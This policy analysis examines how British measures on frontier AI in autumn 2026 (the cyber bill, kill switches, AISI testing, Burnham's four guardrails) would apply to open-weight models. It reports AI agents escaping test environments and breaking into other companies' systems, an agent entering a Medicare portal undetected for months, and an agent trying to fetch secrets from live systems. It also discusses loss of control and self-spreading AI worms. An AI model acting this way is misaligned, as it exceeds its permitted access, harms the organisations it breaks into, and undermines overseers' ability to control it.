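Ministers began warning publicly about frontier AI again in autumn 2026, and by the end of November the prime minister was leading the warnings. He and his colleagues feared that people would lose control of AI systems, or that attackers would use those systems against British services. They said much less about open models. Some of their measures help defenders whatever kind of model an attacker uses, but most of the others work only if the developer still controls the model.

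### After the summer's break-ins

Over the summer, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped from test environments and broke into other companies' systems, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. This happened during the developers' own tests rather than in attacks by strangers who had downloaded a model, which helps to explain why the debate that followed was more about controlling models than publishing them. In August, Kanishka Narayan, the new AI minister, said that regulation was possible.

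The government already had a suitable bill in Parliament, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Later in August it proposed changes to the bill that could ban providers of essential services from using technology that posed a national security risk, and make them remove or modify what they had already installed (Howse (2026), in *UK essential-services providers face tech supplier curbs under cyber bill tweaks*). Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* counts 64 government amendments in all and quotes Lord Holmes, who said ministers could make companies send technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for clearance before signing them.

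If "technology" includes AI models, these powers would partly work on an open one. For example, if a water company had downloaded a Chinese model to schedule its pumps, ministers could order the company to delete its copy, and it would have to obey. But the order would not stop a gang planning to attack the pumps from keeping its own copy.

Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported that in early September ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security. This came closer to dealing with release than any other idea attributed to ministers that autumn. With such powers, ministers could tell the developer of a closed model to stop serving certain customers. If the model were open, they could make British websites stop hosting the weights and perhaps have internet providers block foreign sites.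 That would slow people down, but anyone who already had a copy could keep using and sharing it. 10 Downing Street did not mention such a power when it described the bill on 1 December.

### What MPs and peers wanted

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill in September. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, went further with a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Such a ban would have to stop developers before they built the system, and so before there were any weights to publish. It would not cover the less capable models that people can already download, and Britain would struggle to enforce it against a laboratory abroad.

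Sobel had also proposed an AI "kill switch" in May, as an amendment to the cyber bill. It would have let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Data-centre operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and practise using it, but could have challenged a shutdown in the High Court. Eleven MPs supported the amendment, but the government did not. In September Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the Lords.

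British emergency powers to cut off AI systems would work only on computers in Britain. If attackers were running an open model in a data centre in Slough, ministers could cut it off there, but the attackers could start another copy wherever they could rent machines. By contrast, the developer of a closed model can shut down every copy it runs. Mark Boost, who heads Civo, a British cloud company that sells an alternative to foreign technology, told ITPro that emergency powers were necessary but solved only half the problem, because Britain relied too heavily on foreign technology.

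The bill updates rules that list certain digital services, including search engines. Two other peers, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones, proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the list to test whether the existing definition included large language models and agents, according to UK Parliament's record of the amendments. Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments connected with statutory powers for AISI. Lord Birt wanted a single Office for Cyber Resilience because he thought a bill covering 12 infrastructure sectors left out too much of the economy. The government resisted having a single regulator, Mondaq reports.

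Of these proposals, statutory powers for AISI could have mattered most for open models, if they had included a right to examine a model before its developer published it.

### The October measures

The reports that the US government had asked American companies to keep their newest models from AISI also came in September. Infosecurity Magazine describes this as the Trump administration blocking access for testers outside the United States. In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, Narayan announced that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

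The dispute showed that AISI's access to open models is more secure than its access to closed ones, because the American government can't stop it from examining weights that anyone can download. However, access to open models usually comes too late to affect their release.

AISI still needs access to closed models for early warning of what open models may be able to do 4 to 7 months later, and each week it waits for that access shortens the warning by a week.

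In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on the day of the speech, Narayan (2026) said that Britain could not "rely solely on the companies developing these technologies" to assess and manage the risks. His examples of present harm were deepfake fraud, "nudification" tools that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and AI-enabled cyber attacks. He also wanted the government to prepare for agents that acted beyond their instructions.

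Much of what Narayan announced was defensive. The government's central monitoring service had cut the time to fix known weaknesses in its systems from 50 days to eight. Officials had also used frontier models to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector software, which engineers then fixed. Narayan said that he and two other ministers would lead urgent work to find more flaws.

This kind of work is still effective when weights are public, because a repaired flaw is closed to attackers whether their model is open or not. If a gang's model finds a weakness ten days after officials do, the gang can get in under the old timetable but not under the new one. Ministers also don't need the developer's cooperation or need to know which model the gang has.

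Narayan's plan for incidents involving AI agents is harder to apply to open models. He said that the NCSC, AISI and the culture department, which had taken over the cyber bill, would develop ways to respond to and contain such incidents. The developer of a closed model can cut off an agent's access and look through the records, but if the agent runs on a downloaded model, investigators first have to find the computer it is running on. Detection may be slow even when a large developer can monitor its own agent. Neal Swaelens, who runs Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that one of OpenAI's agents had got into an Australian Medicare portal and that it took months for anyone to detect and disclose it.

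Security companies mostly welcomed the package but disagreed about what should follow. Richard Wainwright of Okta wanted ministers to consider kill switches. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks warned against "heavy-handed regulation" that would make Britain less competitive. Swaelens thought compulsory reporting would achieve little unless companies monitored their agents while the agents were working, and that much would depend on how the law defined "frontier" and "incident".

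Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute made the more basic criticism that the measures put no obligations on developers and gave regulators no new powers. She was right about the package as announced. Narayan had promised changes to the cyber bill, but the government was still exploring what they might be. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) notes that ministers planned to work out the details with Parliament, technical experts and operators.

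The argument for growth appeared here too. Later in October the chancellor published a plan for AI resilience and security. The CBI, an employers' group, praised it partly because, it said, firms would adopt AI faster once they were confident it was safe. It also welcomed the plan's funding for an AI Economics Institute and local AI partnerships.

 The CBI said that the next task was to get AI into use across every firm and region.

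### The new clause in the cyber bill

A week after Narayan's speech, the government proposed its AI amendment to the bill. Elle Smith read it as a broad power over AI companies anywhere in the world and said ministers could penalise those that did not comply. Smith also complained that the government had introduced it at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving about a day for proper scrutiny.

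A month later, after peers had added the clause and MPs had debated it, Jack Miller interpreted it more narrowly, as a power to gather information after a loss of control. According to Miller, Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, and he replied that he might have to write to her.

The government's stated purpose fits Miller's account better. Telecompaper summarised that purpose as learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing them from recurring. But regulations would set out the detail later, so the result could still be closer to what Smith feared.

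On Smith's reading, the clause could cover open models. If an energy company built a system on an open-weight model, the model's developer might count as a critical supplier, and ministers could demand tests. But the company could have downloaded the model without telling anyone. The developer might have no contract with the company, no British office and no idea that it had become a supplier. Even if the developer agreed to the tests, the weights would already be public. Bad results could lead the company to stop using the model, but the developer could not withdraw it from anyone else.

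On Miller's reading, the clause would apply only after something had gone wrong, and who held the useful records would depend on the model. The developer of a closed model has logs of what an agent asked for and what the model answered. With an open model, only the organisation running the agent has such logs, if it kept any. Investigators would therefore need the power to question users as well as developers.

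Miller's main criticism was that the clause would not cover near misses. His own company had caught one of its agents trying to fetch secrets from its live systems. Because the attempt had no consequences, reporting it would be voluntary under the bill. In October ministers had said they would look at how to identify and report near misses.

At the start of December, 10 Downing Street was still promising to pass the bill. It would require serious attacks on essential services to be reported to the authorities within 24 hours, and companies that cut corners would face larger fines. Like the repairs to government software, these rules don't depend on where an attacker got an AI model.

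### An attack on the benefits system

The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that in November 2026 the NCSC warned Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical national infrastructure within two years. In its May 2025 assessment, which looked ahead only to 2027, the NCSC had judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely. The new warning is much more urgent, but it doesn't necessarily conflict with the assessment, because it runs to late 2028 and an AI-powered attack need not be fully automated.

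In the last full week of the month, someone launched a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and the state pension. On 30 November, in his first appearance before the Liaison Committee of Commons select committee chairs, Andy Burnham said the speed and nature of the activity indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, he added that officials had taken services offline as a precaution, that payments were continuing and that there was no evidence that anyone had taken personal data.

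That judgement is provisional. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reports that investigations were continuing and nobody had established who was responsible. The attack's speed suggests AI was used, but ordinary automated tools are fast too. Burnham's reported remarks don't identify the AI tools, so the attack is not yet evidence either way about open models. The model's developer may have records that would help the police if the attackers used a closed model, but not if they ran an open one on their own machines.

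Burnham also told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no totals, so if there were 20 reports in those six months, November could have had 21 or 2,000. Some of the increase may also reflect closer checking for AI use, since by November any technician investigating a break-in had reason to ask whether AI was involved.

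Burnham ordered an urgent investigation of the attack and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. He also promised to pass the cyber bill, but the bill did not yet cover the department that had been attacked. 10 Downing Street said the government would table an amendment committing it to review whether the new rules should extend to government services.

The Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last spending review. Downing Street did not say how the new money would be split between testing and defence. The split matters for open models because testing helps most before a release, while stronger defences continue to help afterwards. A National Cyber Action Plan, which ministers had promised in July, was due on 9 December.

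### The letter from AISI

Burnham's larger warning came from AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who had written to him the day before the hearing. In the passages he read to MPs from *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), they said companies were using AI to build their next models. They said this was accelerating and might lead to "recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds more capable AI without any human involvement. They thought capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they remained "highly uncertain".

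They were firmer about existing safety methods. According to The Straits Times, they said these methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence the methods will be adequate for much more capable systems.

In 2023, officials had reported that experts disagreed about the risk of losing control of AI. Now the government's own specialists were telling the prime minister that loss of control was a real possibility on the current course, and he was repeating this to Parliament. Burnham seems to have changed his mind recently. According to LBC, he admitted that he had needed persuading to put an AI minister in the Cabinet and said he was now "extremely relieved" to have done so.

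The passages he read out concern how companies build and supervise models, not whether they publish them. But publishing a model could make some attacks harder to stop. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, told the BBC that he expected many hacking incidents in 2027, some possibly involving AI "worms" that copy themselves between computers (IBTimes UK). A developer could stop a worm that relied on its closed model by blocking access, but no company could switch off a worm that carried an open model with it or found copies on the machines it infected. Such a worm would need computers powerful enough to run the model, which would limit where it could spread.

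### The four guardrails

Burnham asked other countries to agree on four guardrails, and said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. He also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. Its job is to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely, so the growth agenda survived.

10 Downing Street's text of the guardrails does not mention open models. The table considers how each would apply to one.

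| Guardrail | While only the developer has the weights | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | The developer can correct the model or switch it off for everyone | Each user can stop one copy, but nobody can stop them all |
| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | The developer can report test results and the misuse it sees | The developer can report test results but sees little misuse |
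| Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks | Experts need the developer's cooperation | Experts can test the model freely, but the developer has few ways left to manage it |
| AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | The developer can refuse or ban customers | Bad actors can download it like anyone else |

Taken literally, the fourth guardrail would rule out publishing any model that gave criminals substantial help. Narayan had told open-source developers in June that the best AI tools would not come from behind closed doors. Ministers could hold both positions by supporting open release for most models and opposing it above some level of danger, but they would have to specify that level. Officials avoided setting one in 2023, and the guardrails don't specify one either.

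AISI had a chance to fill the gap. Downing Street said it would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. AISI's researchers had already recommended that outsiders retrain a model's weights before release to see how much harm it could do. A standard based on that recommendation would make the second and third guardrails useful for open models, because the developer would be warned while it could still decide against release.

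The G20 is a better place than Westminster to try this. Its members include the United States, China and France, the home countries of Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, so an agreement could bind developers who are largely beyond the reach of British law. As Donald Trump and Xi Jinping prepared to discuss AI safety, Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, linked the growing popularity of Chinese open models to the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer.

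But the G20 is slow. Its leaders meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long. If the lag AISI measured in 2026 held, open models would match the cyber skills of November 2026's closed models between March and June 2027. China would also have to agree to limits on the open models its companies had been releasing with great success.

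At home, Burnham was still asking companies to cooperate. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, told ITPro in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that Britain should not need the companies' permission and should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. That might work for a company that would lose British customers, but a laboratory can post its weights on a foreign website without operating in Britain.

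### What developers proposed, and what DeepSeek did

By then, some of the companies were asking for stricter rules than Burnham had proposed. On the day of the hearing, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested to the American Congress that governments should have the authority to block the training or release of a model, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Such a power would work on open models because officials could use it before the weights were public. British ministers never announced plans for it, even in the testing bill they postponed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Burnham's call for a global pact.

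David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the big companies. He argued that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs but that the plan would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use. His objection has some force for open models, since thousands of people adapt them and few could pay for an audit. A rule that applied only to the first release of a very capable model would avoid most of that cost, but it would also leave out the smaller downloadable models that safety advocates have long worried about, according to Ya Libnan.

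In December 2026 DeepSeek set conditions under which it would withhold models from download. It had already published V4-Pro, one of the two open models in AISI's cyber study. Withholding a future model of that kind could do more to keep dangerous weights out of circulation than anything in the cyber bill. No British law required DeepSeek to set these conditions, and it can change them without British approval. Copies of V4-Pro already downloaded will keep working.

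If DeepSeek does withhold a model's weights, AISI will also lose the easy access that publication gave it. It will have to ask the Chinese company for permission to test the weights, or test the model through whatever service the company offers.
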